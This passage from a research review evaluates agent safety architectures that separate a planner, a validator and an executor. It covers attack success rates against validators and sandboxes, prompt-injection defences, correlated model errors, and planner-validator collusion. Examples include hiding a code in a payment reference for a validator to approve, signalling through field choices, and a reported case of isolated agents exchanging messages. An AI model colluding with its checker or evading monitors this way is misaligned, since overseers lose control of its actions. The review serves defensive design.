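- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file

The tests ran the cases on eight versions of the system, from an agent that acts directly to the configuration that Jing calls "deployed". Five of the disguised operations could not have run on the test computer, so the attack figures use the other 117. The table shows the five versions that Jing considers comparable.

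| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | None |
| Validator that matches text in commands | 43.6% | None |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | None |
| The same, with a file check before execution | 30.8% | None |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Jing calculated these figures as if no human were watching. When the validator returned "ask", Jing counted the action as carried out, assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request. A careful manager would have stopped some of these attacks.

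Only the last two steps in the table add a single mechanism, so only they isolate its effect. In the first, the executor checks that the file it is about to run is exactly the one the validator approved. This made no difference to the disguised attacks, but the system blocked 90.3% of altered actions and misused approvals, up from 61.3%. This is good evidence for bound approvals, though it comes from only 31 cases.

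The other step adds the sandbox, which limits where commands can write regardless of what the validator decides. The sandbox stopped 27 attacks that had succeeded without it, and no new attacks succeeded.

The earlier steps change several things at once. Compared with the text-matching validator, the full architecture accepts structured actions, handles faults more safely and keeps a complete log, so it is unclear which of these changes lowered the attack success rate from 43.6% to 30.8%. Jing also tested a version that accepts only structured actions, and 22.2% of attacks succeeded. But only 18 of the attacks could be written in that form, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

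The sandbox's large contribution complicates the case for separation, because a single agent with no validator can also run in a sandbox, and none of the eight versions tested had that combination. The study therefore supports using both, but it doesn't show how much the separate roles would add for a company that already has a good sandbox. A sandbox offers little help with invoice 7731, because a fraudulent payment leaves through the same permitted channel as an honest one.

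### How solid the 7.7% is

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 runs gave a usable result. Five of those 66 attacks (7.6%) had an effect. The similar rate is weak support for the simulation, because the simulation predicted that five of the 94 attacks would succeed, and none of them was among the five that did.

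Jing gives better evidence by directly comparing 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and then off. Switching it off let 45 more attacks through, and every attack that succeeded with it on also succeeded with it off. Five attacks had an effect with the sandbox on, and Jing classes one of them as a genuine escape.

The headline rates also exclude the openly dangerous operations. Jing reports a separate "false allow" rate of 29.7% for the full architecture and 23.0% with the sandbox. These percentages match 22 and 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases, so the system seems to have let through a larger share of the obvious dangers than of the disguised ones. Some of the cases counted as allowed were probably "ask" verdicts that a person could have refused, but the 7.7% alone would still give a company too favourable a picture.

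### Instructions without a barrier

For comparison, Jing instructed three commercial models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. Overall, they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. The next table is based on each model's majority verdict over the five runs.

| Model | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
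|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | None |

Jing counted each request for confirmation as permission, which makes the models look worse than they might be in practice. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. With a person there to answer, the models would have stopped more attacks. They would also have interrupted more work, since DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on ordinary tasks.

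The models were also inconsistent, which supports one of the main complaints about model validators. Depending on the model, all five runs of a case gave the same verdict in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, even though Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Jing's rule-based validator doesn't have this problem and uses no tokens, while the models cost an average of 22 cents per decision.

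### Refusals, delays and lost records

The validator approved all 54 ordinary tasks. The six false denials came from the sandbox, which did not allow changes in some folders where the validator permitted work. A company would have the same problem if its validator approved payments of up to 50,000 dollars but its bank blocked any above 40,000. Jing recommends making the validator's and sandbox's limits match, which would probably remove most of these false denials. But widening the sandbox to match the validator could let more attacks through, and Jing did not test that.

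The rate of false denials is also uncertain. The simulation first refused 11 tasks, and Jing removed five after finding that it had misclassified file reads as changes. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty. The validator and the executor look up earlier approvals in the log, so checks slowed down as the log grew. With 50,000 entries, which Jing expects a modest deployment to reach in a month or two, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. After Jing changed how the program reads the log, those times fell to 0.8 and 228 milliseconds.

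The log also lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of them with two programs, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs write one at a time ended the losses in Jing's tests, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. A company whose agents pay many invoices in parallel would need this fix, because an executor that cannot find the record of an approval cannot check whether it has already used that approval.

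Jing found this flaw and three others by running the tests rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the validator reject valid actions, so the system looked stricter than intended. Such an error would improve the attack results in any test that didn't also measure whether legitimate work got done.

### A validator that asks for evidence

Jing's rules apply to the action itself. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a rule-based validator that also requires supporting documents. For example, an agent that wants to install new software on a live system needs an approved change ticket. The validator checks each document's source, date and signature, and it doesn't accept other documents in place of the required one, however many there are. A prohibition overrides everything else. If evidence is missing or no rule covers the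 action, the validator sends the action to a person.

The main test used 60,000 computer-generated cases. The validator gave the right verdict in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action it should have stopped. A conventional system that grants permissions by job role wrongly allowed an action in 50.5% of cases.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues then removed six controls, one at a time, and measured how often the validator wrongly allowed an action.

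| Control removed | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Requirement for evidence | 28.7% |
| Priority of prohibitions over permissions | 21.2% |
| Review of actions that no rule covers | 12.8% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 8.9% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.08% |

This is a cleaner procedure than adding several mechanisms at once, but the answer key followed the same logic as the validator, so removing a rule that a tenth of the cases depend on will produce errors in about a tenth of the cases. The percentages therefore reflect how many cases of each kind the generator produced, and a company can't use them to tell which control matters most for its own work. All six controls are also parts of the validator, so the test doesn't show what a separate planner or executor adds.

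### When the rules were too cautious

A smaller test scored systems against human judgment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, covering public administration, company IT and data handling. Two people judged the scenarios separately, without seeing any system's answers, and agreed on all 150. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, sent 20 for review and denied 50.

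The rule-based validator agreed with the two people in 80.0% of cases. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google that anyone can download, agreed with them in 97.3%. Neither allowed an action that the two people would have stopped, but the test included 70 such actions, so the true rate of wrongly allowing them could be as high as about 4% for either validator.

The validator made 30 errors, and in each one it sent a permissible action to a person for review. It did this with more than a third of the 80 permissible actions, which risks approval fatigue. Gemma made this mistake once, and its other three errors were sending actions for review that it should have denied.

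The result is weak evidence about rules in general. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran the same policy in two other rule engines, one of them Cedar, and got the same 30 needless reviews. Their own provisional answers had also marked those 30 cases for review. The policy was more cautious than the two judges, and every engine applied it as written.

Gemma's success is compatible with Jing's finding that language models permit most attacks, because the tests were different. Gemma received the facts of each case along with summaries of the relevant law, and nobody was trying to disguise a dangerous action. Jing's models had only a general instruction and faced disguised commands. A model may well judge honest, well-described cases better than a cautious set of rules does and still fail against an attacker.

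The rule-based validator answered in about 10 milliseconds on average and handled 40,040 further requests without an error. Gemma took 1.34 seconds per case, but it ran on a remote service, so the speed comparison is only rough. No agent carried out tasks in these tests, so they measure the quality of the verdicts and not how much work gets done.

### Limiting what the agent reads

A validator can also control what comes back from a tool. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a checkpoint between an agent and a company's databases. The checkpoint holds the database credentials and applies fixed rules that can refuse or narrow a request and remove records, fields or passwords from the reply before the agent sees it. The data owner sets the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it. The planner is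 an ordinary agent that chooses its next step after each reply, and the checkpoint acts as both validator and executor.

The researchers ran 3,621 trials, testing four models on 71 tasks in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if its answer contained a protected value, or if it made a forbidden change. The next table compares agents given only six written rules for handling data with agents given the same rules and the checkpoint.

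| Outcome | Written rules only | With the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 52.1% | None |
| Forbidden change made | 5.5% | None |
| Request fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work finished without a failure or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

For high-impact actions, the third row matters more than the first. Most of the failures involved agents reading something they should not have, and forbidden changes were rare even without the checkpoint. The task families also varied greatly in size. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each family equally, the checkpoint reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, which is a large effect but smaller than in the raw figures.

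The fall in fulfilled requests is less serious than it looks, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy forbade or held for approval and should not have been fulfilled. On the 54 tasks where the checkpoint changed a request or removed part of a reply, agents still did what the user asked in 71.7% of cases. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which Millstone and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate how often the checkpoint would interfere with ordinary work.

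They also compared the checkpoint with a language model that reviewed the agent's messages. With one of the four agent models, failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer and in none with the checkpoint. The reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data or made the change, so this is evidence about when to check, not about whether a model could do the checkpoint's job as well as rules do. The reviewer needed 930 extra model calls and the checkpoint needed none, though nobody measured the delay the checkpoint added.

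In 20 of the tasks, a second language model played an attacker that changed its approach after each reply. Failures fell from 74.9% of completed runs to 0.9%. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but the attacker did not know how the checkpoint worked.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of the checkpoint; their employer, Redpanda Data, runs a fuller one. The simplified version could hold a request for human approval but could not carry it out once approved, so the results don't cover the step that matters most for a large payment.

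### Checking plans for mistakes

The three studies above concern actions that an agent should not take, while *Prefix Executability*, from researchers at Oracle, concerns actions that cannot work, such as updating a customer record that doesn't exist. Its system, Dual-Loop, has a planner, a verifier and an executor. The verifier is a language model that checks whether the planned tools exist, their arguments are valid and each step has the information it needs. The planner can submit up to five versions of a plan. The executor then works in a ReAct loop with the approved plan as guidance, and no validator checks its individual actions.

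The researchers compared this with the same system without the verifier. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. A run counts as valid throughout if the software accepted every action in it.

| Tasks | Valid throughout, no verifier | Valid throughout, with verifier | Task completed, no verifier | Task completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls in several steps) | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
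| ToolSandbox (tools that change stored data) | 48% | 94% | 69% | 63% |
| Airline and retail service | 93% | 93% | 51% | 46% |

On the first two sets, the verifier prevented many invalid actions but did not increase the number of tasks completed. Agents without it usually recovered when the software rejected an action. With an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, 93.2% of the successful BFCL runs without a verifier included at least one invalid action.

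How much it helps to prevent an invalid action depends on the task. An agent that tries to delete a contact with the wrong identifier gets an error message and tries again. But if an agent has already paid half of an invoice when it finds that it can't pay the rest, somebody has to sort out the remainder. The benchmark counts the two invalid actions the same, even though preventing the second is worth more.

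The verifier gave no clear benefit on the airline and retail tasks, which come closest to high-impact work. Few runs contained an invalid action even without the verifier, and the lower completion rate with it could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plan goes out of date once the customer replies, but they did not test this. PolicyGuide's gains on similar airline tasks are consistent with this explanation, because its verifier checked again after every customer message.

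On the airline and retail tasks, the version with the verifier used about 3% more tokens and took 22% longer than the version without it. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, where all versions started from the same plan, a GPT-5.4 verifier with up to five rounds added about 41,000 tokens and almost three minutes to each task. The share of valid runs rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval: −1.8 to +3.0).

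### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Test | Failures | Legitimate work | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | 7.7% of disguised attacks succeeded, compared with 98.3% for direct action | 48 of 54 ordinary tasks went through | 4 to 6 milliseconds per check, rising as the log grows |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, legal scenarios | No wrongly allowed actions | 50 of 80 permissible actions went through without a person | About 10 milliseconds per check, measured separately |
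| Millstone and colleagues | 0.2% of trials, compared with 57.6% for written rules | 60.9% of requests fulfilled, compared with 79.1% | No extra model calls; delay not measured |
| *Prefix Executability*, airline and retail | 7% of runs had an invalid action, with or without the verifier | 46% of tasks completed, compared with 51% | 3% more tokens, 22% more time |

The percentages in the second column are not directly comparable, because each counts a different kind of event among a different set of cases. Jing counts attacks, most of the failures Millstone and colleagues count are exposures of data, and the Oracle researchers tested without an attacker.

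When a validator sends an action to a person, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues count the result as safe, while Jing counts it as permission. Under Jing's rule, Gemma's three errors on actions it should have denied would be successful attacks, and the 30 needless reviews requested by the rule-based validator would be completed work. Gemma would then look less safe than the rule-based validator and no more useful, although neither validator's answers had changed.

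In all four studies, the researchers tested systems they had built, and none reports a replication by an outside team. The tests of Parallax and VReAct have the same weakness. This matters even if the developers are honest, because they are likely to test the dangers they designed for.

Outsiders have retested a few related systems, and the results varied with the model and the tasks. One of these systems, Progent, limits an agent's tool calls with fixed rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which used a small, weak model as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task completion also fell, from about 45% to 26%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested two other models and reports that Progent preserved ordinary work on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended, the same two models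 completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without any defence.

*AgentDyn* (2026), the paper that introduced those tasks, gives an extreme example. A defence that fixed its plan in advance had an attack success rate of zero on the fully open-ended tasks, but its agents completed none of them. A low attack success rate is therefore meaningless without the share of legitimate tasks completed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many defences on one benchmark and found that the stronger ones generally either reduced the work completed or took more time, while simple changes to the prompt gave little protection.

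Fixed test sets can also overstate how well a system will hold up against adversaries who adapt to it.

### Removing one role at a time

*AgentSys* (2026) reports the closest existing test of what each component contributes. Its system keeps outside text away from the main agent, and a validator decides when to clean the text that does get through. Without the isolation, 8.62% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and agents completed 62.49% of ordinary tasks. When the system cleaned everything instead of letting the validator choose, 0.18% of attacks succeeded, but completed tasks fell to 50.85%. In that design, the validator mainly preserved useful work. The developers ran this test themselves, on one small model, and their components don't correspond exactly to a planner, a validator and an executor.

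To settle the question, an independent team would have to remove each role in turn and run every version on the same realistic tasks:

- **No validator.** The executor carries out any properly formed proposal.
- **No separate planner.** One model reads outside text and chooses each action as it goes, but a validator still checks every action and only the executor holds the credentials.
- **No separate executor.** The planner holds the credentials, and only its instructions tell it to obey the validator.

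The team would also need the complete design and a single unprotected agent for comparison. It should run all five versions with and without a sandbox, to fill the gap in Jing's study. Real people should answer the "ask" verdicts, so that the team doesn't have to assume they always approve or always refuse. The team would measure unauthorised actions, completed tasks, false denials, delay and reviewers' time in the same way for every version.

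The version without a separate planner would be especially informative, because frozen plans seem to reduce completed work the most. If that version allowed no more unauthorised payments than the complete design, a company could let its agent adapt its plans freely and focus on the validator and the executor. If unauthorised payments rose sharply, keeping outside text away from the planner would mean accepting the lost work.

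## Whether planner and validator can fail together or collude

A validator is useful only if it catches what the planner gets wrong. People often use "collusion" to describe three different ways it can fail to do so.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does separating the roles help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated error:** both components make the same mistake without any contact | Two models read "1.200" on a German invoice as 1.2 instead of 1,200 | No |
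| **Persuasion:** the planner's text leads the validator to approve | The planner repeats a fraudster's explanation for a new account number, and the validator accepts it | Yes, if the text never reaches the validator |
| **Coordination:** both components work towards an end that the check is meant to prevent | The planner puts a code in the payment reference, and the validator approves payments that carry it | Partly, because it limits contact but not shared aims |

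Only coordination is collusion in the ordinary sense, and Jing left it out of the tests. Most of the available measurements concern correlated error.

### How often both fail

Suppose the planner proposes a wrong payment in 5% of cases and the validator gives a wrong verdict in 10%. If their errors are independent, both fail in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of cases. If their errors tend to fall on the same cases, the share is

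P = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

- P is the share of cases in which the planner is wrong and the validator approves.
- p is the planner's error rate, here 0.05.
- q is the validator's error rate, here 0.10.
- r is the correlation between the two components' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they overlap more.

The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying the correlation by it gives a share of cases. With r = 0.5, P = 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.065, or about 3.8%. The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here, because the planner and validator can't fail together more often than the planner fails.

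The next table applies the formula to 1,000 payments, of which the planner gets 50 wrong.

| Correlation | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments approved | Correct payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 18 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 38 | 62 |

The validator is right 90% of the time in every row. In the last row it stops only a quarter of the wrong payments, but it also refuses the fewest correct ones, so the staff who use it might well prefer it. A company that knows only its validator's overall accuracy can't tell which row describes it.

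### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

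Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company.

Raw agreement can exaggerate similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

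κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. This version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

The models in both studies are now old, but a newer study found the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. On questions about safety, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each question hardly changed the correlation among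 frontier models on the main test, which suggests that question difficulty alone does not explain the shared errors.

These correlations can be used in the formula because phi, the usual measure for records of right and wrong answers, equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) points this out and reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the nine verdicts held about as much information as two independent ones.

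People's errors overlap too, though probably less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those figures compare the size of errors, so they can't be used in the formula, but they suggest that a second model may help less than a second employee.

The overlap in models' errors varies with the task. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between models with those names across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A company therefore can't assume that a published correlation for a pair of models holds for invoices.

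### When one model checks another

In most of these studies, every model answers the same question, whereas a validator judges an answer the planner has already given. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the planner-validator arrangement. It tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with one model solving each problem and another judging the solution.

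They measure a validator's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share that were correct before checking. In the payment example, the planner is right 95% of the time. A validator whose errors are independent of the planner's raises this to 99.4% among approved payments, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only 0.9 points.

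Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from a different family of related models. Validators accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Even across families, they accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they already check it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

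Checking also helped most on tasks where it is easier than solving, such as Sudoku, and less on tasks where it takes the same knowledge as solving. By analogy, a model should be better at checking that an invoice matches a purchase order than at deciding what a clerk meant by "deal with". But the invoice check is also the one that ordinary code can do. The experiments tested open models on single questions and answers, so the size of the gains may differ for current agents.

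### Familiar work and persuasive text

A validator may also favour some proposals because of how they are written. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The nine models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

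*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in four older model families. Judges supported answers from models in their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The preference shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge, so familiar wording may explain much of it.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a much larger effect in hiring, where model evaluators favoured applications written by their own model family at rates of 67% to 82%. But models don't always favour their own work. When GPT-5-mini graded its own statistical reports on criminal sentencing in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), it gave slightly lower scores overall than human graders did.

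Unlike favouritism, persuasion requires the planner to make an argument. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), judge models released in 2026 are hardly affected by the order of two answers, but emotional wording and appeals to authority can still change their verdicts. With emotional wording, 90% of the variation in changed verdicts came from the item rather than the judge, so some rewrites swayed almost every model and others almost none. Replacing one model validator with another would give little protection against a rewrite that sways nearly all of them.

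The planner can expose the validator to a fraudster's appeal to authority without intending to, for example by summarising an email that claims the finance director has authorised an urgent change of account.

### The supervisor who takes a bribe

Economists have studied collusion between a checker and the person being checked. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole describes an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker's results depend partly on effort and partly on conditions the owner can't see. When conditions are easy, the worker wants the owner to think they are hard, because then less effort earns the same pay. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, and he can hide this proof but not forge it. If it shows that conditions are easy, the worker can gain by paying the supervisor to report that he found nothing.

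The owner can prevent bribery by paying the supervisor more for the proof than the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also make the worker's pay depend less on results, so that the worker gains less from hiding the proof. Both measures cost the owner something, so a supervisor open to bribes is worth less to the owner than an honest one, even if no bribe is paid.

Software earns no wages, so the owner can't outbid a bribe. It still matters what each component gains from an approval, and for a model the nearest equivalent to pay is whatever its developers rewarded in training. If a company tunes both its planner and its validator to complete more tasks, both score better when a doubtful payment goes through, even though neither has offered the other anything. The remedy that follows from Tirole's model is to score the validator on whether its approvals and refusals are correct.

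If trusted software attaches the supplier's ledger entry to every verdict, a validator might still ignore the entry but can't forge one.

Tirole's worker and supervisor have to strike a bargain and trust each other to keep it. Two copies of one model might not need to, because if training has given one copy a tendency to let certain payments through, the other has it too. None of the studies of shared errors above tested for this, so it remains possible but unmeasured.

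When people collude in fraud, losses tend to be larger. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of fraud cases, *Report to the Nations*, the median loss was 75,000 dollars when one person acted alone, 135,000 with two people and 329,000 with three or more. One likely reason is that colluders can get around separation of duties, but large schemes may simply need more people, and the survey covers only discovered frauds.

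Designers can limit contact between components to guard against collusion, but the isolation may fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

### Two architectures and what they assume

ElBendary (2026) claims that the design in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* defends against collusion that emerges among agents. One verifier checks an operation's conditions before an agent acts, and another checks the result afterwards. Each verifier handles one contract, which specifies what the operation requires and must produce. Ordinary code checks that the contract is the approved version, and a mismatch goes to a person. When a case ends, the agents lose their working memory of it.

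These measures would remove some opportunities for coordination. A planner and validator could not use working memory to carry an arrangement from one invoice to the next, and a code in the payment reference would not affect a verifier that ignores that field. But ElBendary describes the supporting arguments as "not formal proofs", and they depend on trustworthy records. An agent may keep a plan in permanent memory if the plan matches the logs of what it did, but the acting agent is responsible for producing those logs. Protection against tampering doesn't prevent false entries from being written in the first place, so software outside the agent's control would have to write the logs.

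The design also relies on models to interpret unstructured text and turn it into facts and candidate judgments for the code to check. Those models could make the same errors as the planner or treat its text as true. ElBendary accepts that an attacker could in theory exploit them, but argues that the structure leaves few opportunities to do so.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a model, AAM/5C, that divides authority further. One layer proposes an act, another decides on it and a third issues the authorisation. An enforcement point then verifies the authorisation before the act goes ahead. Goujon argues that no layer other than the deciding one can by itself widen what the system authorises, as long as intact components have vouched for the inputs to the decision.

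The words "by itself" mean that the claim does not cover collusion between layers, and the condition about inputs means that it does not cover a common kind of fraud. If the component that certifies supplier records certified the account number in the email, the payment of invoice 7731 would have a valid authorisation and still go to the fraudster.

Goujon labels this argument a reasoned heuristic and claims a guarantee only for something narrower, which is that every act the system admits carries a verified authorisation. Even that assumes that:

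- a correct enforcement point stands on every path to action
- nobody has compromised the signing keys
- the act carried out is identical to the one verified

The book reports no measurements. Its guarantee would help if the planner tried to bypass the validator, but not if the validator approved a bad proposal.

### Which remedies help

A validator that uses rules instead of a model is immune to persuasive text and has no aims to share with the planner, so rules are the strongest remedy for persuasion and coordination. Correlated errors can still enter through the facts or the policy. If one model extracts the amount from an invoice, and both the planner and the rule use that amount, an extraction error affects both. A model that drafts the rules can also build its own misunderstanding into them.

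Using different forms of expression may reduce that last risk. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn written requirements into formal specifications, either twice in the same language or once in each of two languages. With two languages, the rate at which wrong specifications shared the same wrong meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another, so most of the shared errors remained.

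The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to use a validator from a different model family. Lu and colleagues found clear benefits from checking across families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports correlations of 0.46 across families and 0.53 within them on a mixed test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between the two among small models that estimated quantities.

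The studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Lu and colleagues gave the validator a finished answer, while the other studies compared answers that models had produced separately. Using a validator from a different model family may therefore reduce the tendency to accept familiar reasoning more than it reduces gaps in knowledge that all models share, though it is still an easy precaution.

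Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. A company with several model validators would have to measure how often they all fail together, because pairwise correlations can understate it.

A weaker model shares fewer errors with a strong one. In the tests by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier models. If these rates applied to the 1,000 payments, a small validator would approve 24 of the 50 wrong ones, and a frontier validator from another provider would approve 34. The small validator would also refuse 316 correct payments,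 compared with 76 for the frontier validator. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, a relatively weak validator failed to find errors in stronger models' answers, so the small validator might do worse than this when checking a strong planner's work.

If the validator receives only structured actions and facts from trusted records, with no free text from the planner, the planner has little room to persuade it. Anthropic withholds its agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. Some structured fields, such as a payment reference, still hold text, and two coordinating models could signal even through the choice between two valid invoice dates. Software can fill in such fields or hide them from the validator. None of this affects correlated error. If the validator also can't see the clerk's own messages, it can't judge consent, which was the difficulty with invoice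 7802.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for agents that belong to different people or organisations. The agents write the rules for their joint work as programs on a public ledger, ordinary software carries out the work under those rules, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a named owner, who bears the penalties for what it does. This meets some of the requirements of Tirole's model, because an owner who stands to lose money has a reason to prevent a corrupt bargain.

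Ruan and Zhang assume that most owners are reasonable and that the agents the system itself provides can be trusted, including one that translates agreements into binding programs. They leave attacks on those agents to later work. Separate ownership also doesn't make errors independent, because a buyer and a bank might run agents built on the same model that miss the same problems. If the owners don't collude, the arrangement is more promising against deliberate coordination than against shared mistakes.

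### What would settle the point

Companies that run these agents could measure correlated error from their own cases. They would need to find the planner's natural mistakes, because a model may spot planted errors more easily than errors it would make itself. A company could randomly sample both approved and refused proposals and have staff work out the right answer from the original documents without seeing the validator's verdict. Reviewing only payments that drew complaints would miss errors that nobody noticed.

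The figure to report is the share of the planner's wrong proposals that the validator approves. If the planner errs in 5% of cases, a sample of 4,000 proposals contains about 200 wrong ones, enough to estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points. The company could send the same 4,000 proposals to a rule-based validator, a copy of the planner's model and a model from another family, each with and without the planner's explanation. The difference in the share of wrong proposals each validator approves with and without the explanation would show the effect of persuasion.

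Coordination needs a separate experiment, because ordinary cases may never trigger it. Researchers could train a planner to mark certain bad payments with a hidden signal and a validator to approve them, then test which restrictions on message fields, memory and contact between the two prevent this. A defence that failed this test would be inadequate, but one that passed would not show how often ordinary training produces such pairs.

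If a validator from another model family approved about 10% of the planner's wrong proposals, in line with its overall error rate, its errors would be close to independent of the planner's and it would be worth its cost. If it approved most of the wrong proposals, the company would do better to spend the money on reliable records, more rules and people who can find information that neither model has.

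## Whether the record lets an auditor reconstruct the decision

A year after the company paid invoice 7731, an auditor may want to know what the agent did, who or what allowed it, which policy version and facts the decision rested on, and why the planner proposed the payment. A shortened decision record for the case might look like this:

| Entry | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
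| Proposal: pay S-204 48,000 dollars to the account in the email | Validator, on receipt | What the agent did |
| Facts: the account on file is a different one | Validator, from the ledger | Policy and facts |
| Verdict: deny under "recent change of account", policy version 12 | Validator | Who allowed it; policy and facts |
| New proposal: pay the same sum to the account on file | Validator, on receipt | What the agent did |
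| Facts: supplier approved, order open for 48,000 dollars, account unchanged for two years | Validator, from the ledger | Policy and facts |
| Verdict: ask under "large sums", policy version 12 | Validator | Who allowed it; policy and facts |
| Approval: finance manager, for this exact payment, once | Approval system | Who allowed it |
| Result: paid, with the bank's reference number | Executor | What the agent did |
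| Reason given: "The new account was refused, so I used the one on file" | Planner | Why the planner proposed it |

Separating the components helps an auditor answer every question except why the planner chose the action, because only the planner can supply its reasons. In a single loop, the same program usually chooses the action, carries it out and writes the log. When the components are separate, the one receiving each handover can log what it received.

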